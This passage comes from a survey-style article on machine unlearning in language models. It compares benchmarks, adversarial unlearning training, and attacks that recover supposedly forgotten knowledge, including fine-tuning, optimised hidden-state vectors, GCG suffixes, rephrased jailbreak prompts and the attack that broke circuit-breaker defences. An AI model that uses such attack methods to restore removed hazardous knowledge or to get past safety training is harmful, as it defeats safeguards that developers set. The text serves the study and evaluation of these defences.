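| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

For a model retrained without the forget set, the shared information was only 0.002 bits. Goel and colleagues also attacked the unlearned models with fine-tuning and direction removal. Across three model families, the shared information correlated with the success of fine-tuning at 0.60 to 0.71 and with the success of direction removal at 0.45 to 0.56. A standard test of whether a text was in the training data had weaker correlations, of 0.24 to 0.51.

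These correlations make the measure a useful warning sign, but the estimates can't be exact. The two parts should add up to the same total for every unlearning method, because the original model and the labels don't change, but the estimated total rises from 0.63 to 0.89 bits.

The value for the retrained model is also puzzling. The paper's examples suggest that the comparison group consists of retain-set questions. A retrained model has learned about the retain-set authors but not the forgotten ones, so one would expect its activations to reflect the difference.

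A more basic limitation is that the measure tests whether a question about an author can be identified as part of the forget set, not whether the model knows where the author was born. The classifiers also train on labelled examples, so they could learn which names belong to the forget set, and unlearning itself can make forget-set questions distinguishable. RMU had the lowest residual knowledge here, but direction removal completely reversed RMU's unlearning in experiments by Łucki and colleagues on different data.

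### Controls in a current benchmark

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) builds many of these controls into a framework for models that take both images and text. It counts an attack as successful only if the model gives the correct forgotten answer, not just an affirmative reply. It also requires a comparison with the plain question, matched results on retained knowledge, and no overlap between the data used to create an attack and the test data. In one attack, an image contains a written request for the forgotten information but not the answer.

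Testers may use attacks whose targets contain the answer, but they must report those results separately. If they supply the first words of an answer, those words do not count towards the score. They must also run any fine-tuning attack, with the same training budget, on a model that learned only the retain set. Classifiers trained on activations must be tested on questions about people who were not in their training data, and compared with classifiers trained on random labels.

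The framework also uses false answers to test the measures of forgetting. Chen, He and colleagues trained one group of models on the true facts and another group without them. Some models in the second group learned false answers to the same questions, and others learned unrelated biographies in the same style. A good measure should distinguish knowledge of the true facts from familiarity with the questions or the format. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, comparing truth ratios with those of a retain-only model scored 0.991, while multiple-choice accuracy scored 0.604.

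One attack adds the same faint pattern to every image. The pattern was optimised on some forget-set images, with their true answers as targets, and tested on others. The attack succeeded in 54% of cases against a model unlearned with NPO and in 56% against the retain-only model, which never learned the facts. Without the retain-only model as a control, the 54% would look like substantial recovery. The attack succeeded in 71% of cases against the model that had learned the facts and not unlearned anything, but the published scores are consistent with a test of 48 cases, so even the difference between 56% and 71% could be due to chance.

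Another check, which used classifiers trained on activations, found almost nothing in a model that had learned the facts. That model scored 0.993 and 0.996 for forgetting at the two layers tested, and the retain-only model scored 0.984 and 0.993. Chen, He and colleagues therefore say that the test discriminates poorly in their setting. Every audit also needs to run its test on a model known to contain the information, because a test that finds nothing before unlearning can't show that unlearning removed anything.

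The overall rankings make less use of the retain-only model and mostly reward lower attack success, even when it falls below that model's level. Gradient ascent ranked first for robustness with 0.881, compared with 0.776 for the retain-only model, but it scored 0.066 for general usefulness, compared with the retain-only model's 0.444. The resulting model resisted the attacks largely because it had lost most of its ability to answer questions.

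## Training unlearned models to resist optimised vectors

An optimised vector is a change to the model's internal state that brings back a forgotten answer. A developer can train the model until that vector no longer works, then search for another one using the new weights. This is a form of adversarial training, which became standard with image classifiers, and several groups have built it into unlearning since 2024. The resulting models usually reveal less under attack than ordinary unlearned models, but fine-tuning still restores much of the knowledge that seemed to have been removed.

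### The inner and outer steps

Suppose we divide the network at some layer into an early part $f_\theta$, which turns a question $x$ into hidden states, and a late part $g_\theta$, which turns hidden states into token probabilities. Let $y$ be the forgotten answer, $\ell$ the cross-entropy loss and $\delta$ a vector that the developer adds to the hidden states. Training then looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

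$$\max_\theta\left\{\mathbb{E}_{F}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\kappa}\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D\setminus F}\Big[\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)),\,y\big)\Big]\right\}.$$

The first average is over the forget set and the second is over the retain set. The objective is from *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), with the retain-set term written out.

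The inner step freezes the weights and minimises over $\delta$, making the forgotten answer as likely as possible, much as an embedding-space attack does. The outer step holds $\delta$ fixed and changes the weights to raise the loss that the inner step lowered. The retain-set term, with weight $\lambda$, stops the outer step from raising that loss by making the model fail at everything.

Yuan and colleagues add $\delta$ to the hidden states because any adversarial prompt has to work by changing them. Searching directly for that change avoids the slow search over tokens.

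The limit $\kappa$ on the size of $\delta$ matters because the target is the complete answer. Without a limit, the vector could supply the whole answer itself, and the outer step would then train the model to ignore its own input. A small vector can presumably restore an answer the model is already close to producing but not supply one the model lacks entirely, though Yuan and colleagues did not measure how much information such a vector can carry.

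An invented example shows what the training rewards. Suppose a model gives a forgotten name whenever the score $w(h+\delta)-b$ is positive, where $h$ is the strength of a feature that the question activates, $\delta$ is the amount an attack adds to that strength, $w$ is the connection from the feature to the name, and $b$ is a penalty that unlearning adds. Before unlearning, $h=2$, $w=2$ and $b=0$, so the score without an attack is 4.

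| Unlearned model | $w$ | $b$ | Score, $\delta=0$ | Score, $\delta=2$ | Score, $\delta=5$ | Score, $\delta=0$, penalty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty | 2 | 6 | −2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Large penalty | 2 | 10 | −6 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| No connection | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

If the adversary can use values of $\delta$ up to 2, the model with the small penalty fails and the other two pass. But the model with the large penalty still has the original connection, so a larger perturbation or fine-tuning that removes the penalty brings the name back. The objective doesn't distinguish between cutting the connection and adding a bigger penalty.

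### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied this idea to refusals, hidden triggers and unlearning. Earlier versions of latent adversarial training (LAT) used an adversary optimised only to make the model do its task badly. Theirs is optimised to make the model produce a particular unwanted output, such as the original text of the Harry Potter books. It perturbs four evenly spaced layers, only at the prompt positions.

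Training against optimised vectors takes much less computation. In the refusal experiments, a method that trains against GCG suffixes needed more than 700 times as many passes through the network.

For the Harry Potter test, Sheshadri and colleagues modified Eldan and Russinovich's method so that it also trains the model to be less likely to produce the books' own wording. They then measured the model's familiarity with the series using several kinds of prompt, and its loss of general knowledge using MMLU.

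| Model | Spanish | Jailbreak prompts | Summaries in prompt | Excerpts in prompt | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 | 0.467 |
| Eldan and Russinovich's method | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.463 |
| Modified method | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.456 |
| Modified method with LAT | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 | 0.439 |

Ordinary unlearning accounts for most of the drop. LAT removes about half or more of what remains in three of the four tests, and lowers the MMLU score by a further 1.7 points. Sheshadri and colleagues did not attack these models with optimised vectors, although such vectors had already extracted names from a model trained to forget Harry Potter that scored close to zero on this familiarity measure.

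Their fine-tuning test on WMDP is more revealing. They took Zephyr-7B models that had unlearned hazardous biology and trained them up to 20 times on the same two forget-set texts. Gradient ascent with LAT had reduced accuracy from 62.5% to 26.9%, close to guessing, but this training raised it to 55.4%, restoring about 80% of the lost accuracy. Without LAT, accuracy recovered completely, rising from 37.4% to 63.0%. Across gradient ascent and RMU, and across biology and cybersecurity, fine-tuning restored an average of 59.9% of the lost accuracy with LAT and 74.7% without it.

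Two texts could hardly have taught the models that many answers, so the models trained with LAT must have kept much of the knowledge.

### Adversarial versions of gradient ascent and NPO

Yuan and colleagues added their objective to gradient ascent and NPO, and called the results AdvGA and AdvNPO. They used RWKU, a benchmark in which a model must forget a real person, such as Stephen King. The table gives the word overlap between the models' answers and the correct answers for questions about the forgotten person and for "neighbour" questions about related facts the model should keep.

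| Method | Llama 3, forget | Llama 3, neighbour | Llama 3.1, forget | Llama 3.1, neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 | 66.2 | 72.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 52.4 | 41.4 |
| AdvGA | 57.2 | 74.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 | 38.3 | 66.7 |
| AdvNPO | 15.5 | 63.3 | 18.7 | 58.6 |

AdvNPO's forget score is less than half of NPO's. However, its neighbour score on Llama 3 is 15.7% lower than NPO's, and AdvGA's on Llama 3.1 is 41.3% lower than plain gradient ascent's. Both drops are larger than the abstract reports, which puts the loss of neighbouring knowledge below 11.6%. Most general abilities changed little, but AdvGA lowered Llama 3.1's score for factual accuracy from 48.7 to 28.8.

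Yuan and colleagues attacked the models by using a search like GCG to find suffixes that made the forgotten answers more likely. The suffixes raised the scores of ordinary unlearned models by up to 15 points, nearly twice the rise for models with adversarial training. Because the search targets contained the answers, part of the rise in both cases could come from the suffixes injecting the answers rather than recovering knowledge from the models. Yuan and colleagues also state that attackers can recover the knowledge in 55.2% of questions, but their results are word-overlap scores, not percentages of questions, and the Llama 3 model unlearned with NPO already scores 40.3 without an attack.

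Suffixes found on the original model worked almost as well on the unlearned one. An attacker may therefore not need the unlearned model's weights, and the two models must still process such inputs similarly.

Two side experiments make it less clear why the training works. In the first, a small random perturbation improved forgetting even without optimisation, while too many inner steps made it worse, so not all of the benefit comes from finding the most damaging vector. In the second, perturbing early layers helped most, but perturbing the embeddings themselves had no effect. Yuan and colleagues suggest that perturbing the embeddings doesn't help because it alters the whole question, whereas a real attack adds a suffix to it. Appending trainable vectors to the question during training would test that explanation.

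### Newer adversaries

Later methods change what the inner step perturbs. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) perturbs the weights instead of the hidden states, because fine-tuning changes weights. Shankar and colleagues explain that NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum of the loss, where a small change to the weights is enough to undo the unlearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) searches for a flatter region, and they report that it also helps against jailbreak prompts.

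*AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the perturbation in the hidden states but applies it only after a warm-up and only when the gradient is small, because attacking a model early in unlearning can make training unstable. A separate penalty discourages updates that improve forgetting but worsen performance on the retain set.

On TOFU, their leakage score, an average of four measures of memorisation, fell from 0.91 to 0.01. A model retrained without the forget set scored 0.29. The unlearned model's lower score is a sign of learned avoidance rather than better erasure. Its answers about the forgotten authors were explicit refusals, and TOFU's own statistical test easily distinguished it from the retrained model, with a log p-value of −9.43.

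It is uncertain how much the adversary contributed to the improvement. With the adversary switched off, the leakage score was 0.94, higher than before unlearning, but a comparable method without an adversary scored 0.20.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, the adversary is a decoder trained to recover forgotten text from a hidden layer. The paper first tests existing unlearning methods by training such decoders on 80% of the forget-set questions and evaluating them on the rest. When asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders attached to layer 28 of the same models gave the correct year, 2005.

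According to the paper, this can happen because a change in the final hidden state that raises every token's score equally does not change the probabilities, so a model can carry information there without affecting its output. But the decoders were trained on other forget-set answers and may have learned to guess, and the paper does not report the same test on a retrained model.

The proposed remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), trains the network so that even a well-trained decoder fails.

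### The circuit-breaker evaluations

A model's apparent resistance depends on how strong the attacks used to test it are. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to stop two chat models, Mistral and Llama 3, from completing harmful requests. They trained the models so that the activations behind harmful text point in directions unrelated to the original ones. Some text attacks then failed completely. Attacks with optimised input vectors still succeeded on 15.7% of requests to Mistral, down from 92.1%, and on 9.6% of requests to Llama 3, down from 80.4%.

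A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the vector attack with a few changes.

| Attack on the defended models | Mistral (%) | Llama 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Different optimiser and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| Same changes, 20 responses per request | 100 | 100 |

Changing the optimiser and the starting point took no extra computation, and Schwinn and Geisler did not tune their settings. The rest of the increase came from collecting 20 responses during each attack and counting the attack as successful if any was harmful, which is reasonable when one harmful answer is enough to do damage.

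The new attack also succeeded on every request to three models without the defence. With success rates at 100%, the test can't show whether circuit breakers made the attack any harder, but it suggests that the original percentages reflected the weakness of one particular search as much as the strength of the defence. Schwinn and Geisler recommend unrestricted vector attacks as a sanity check. Such attacks nearly always succeed in other fields, so if one fails, the tester should first suspect a problem with the attack.

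### Whether resistance shows removal

A model may still hold the facts even when a thorough attack on its input fails to recover them. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) rephrased WMDP's biology questions as poems and conversations, translated them, and put irrelevant text in front of them. Hindi filler text raised the accuracy of a model unlearned with ELM to 57.3%, but no prompt had much effect on a model unlearned with RMU. Simple classifiers trained on the RMU model's hidden states did not detect the knowledge either, and Jang and colleagues describe its knowledge removal as robust.

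The fine-tuning experiments by Łucki and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues contradict that description. RMU with LAT also withstood the prompts, but Jang and colleagues note that it had lost general ability. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the biology score of a model trained with this combination rose to 43.0% after further training on two texts.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* tests several methods with both GCG and fine-tuning on a benchmark of news articles. The GCG column gives word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other columns give verbatim recall of the articles on a scale from 0 to 100.

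| Method | Under GCG | Recall before fine-tuning | Recall after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.175 | 56.3 | – |
| NPO | 0.113 | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.109 | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.096 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| PARS | 0.093 | 0.9 | 26.8 |

The methods scored almost the same under GCG, which extracted little even from the model that had unlearned nothing. Fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set produced clear differences between them. By these figures, PARS then scored 35% lower than NPO with SAM, although the paper's text gives 61%. On TOFU, PARS and plain NPO had identical scores after fine-tuning.

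The SimNPO model ended well above the model that had unlearned nothing, so the fine-tuning must also have taught it some of the text.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, share Deeb and Roger's concern about facts inserted by fine-tuning, so they avoid TOFU and the news benchmark used to test PARS. Their method also has an inner step, in which they use the forget set to briefly train a removable add-on to the model and bring out the unwanted knowledge. They compute the unlearning update while the add-on is active and, like Xiao and colleagues, keep the update away from high-variance directions.

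After fine-tuning on similar but separate data, RepSelect still reduced the probability of forgotten answers 4 to 40 times as much as five common methods did. Worked examples in the prompt recovered almost nothing, and MMLU scores stayed within 1–2% of the original. Unlearning with each method stopped once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a fixed small amount. On WMDP biology with Llama 3.1, only RepSelect had unlearned much by that point, so the large ratios partly reflect how little the other methods had unlearned before fine-tuning.

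Sondej and colleagues left out jailbreaks, arguing that these target refusal training. But enhanced GCG has recovered knowledge from models unlearned with RMU and NPO, which do not use refusal training. RepSelect's resistance to optimised inputs is therefore unknown. The method in *BLADE*, by contrast, has been tested against GCG, and withstood it better than it withstood fine-tuning.

A model's failure to resist optimised vectors is equally poor evidence that it has kept a fact, since the vectors of Chen, Xu and colleagues also worked on a model that had never learned the answers. A model that resists vectors aimed at the complete answer therefore behaves differently from one that never knew the answer. Adversarial training encourages this difference when its inner step uses the complete answer as the target.

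The studies of adversarial unlearning used text prompts, token suffixes and fine-tuning, but vectors optimised to make a model begin its answer affirmatively would give a fairer test. The studies also generally treated lower scores as better, whereas Ghosal and colleagues compared their model with a retrained one.
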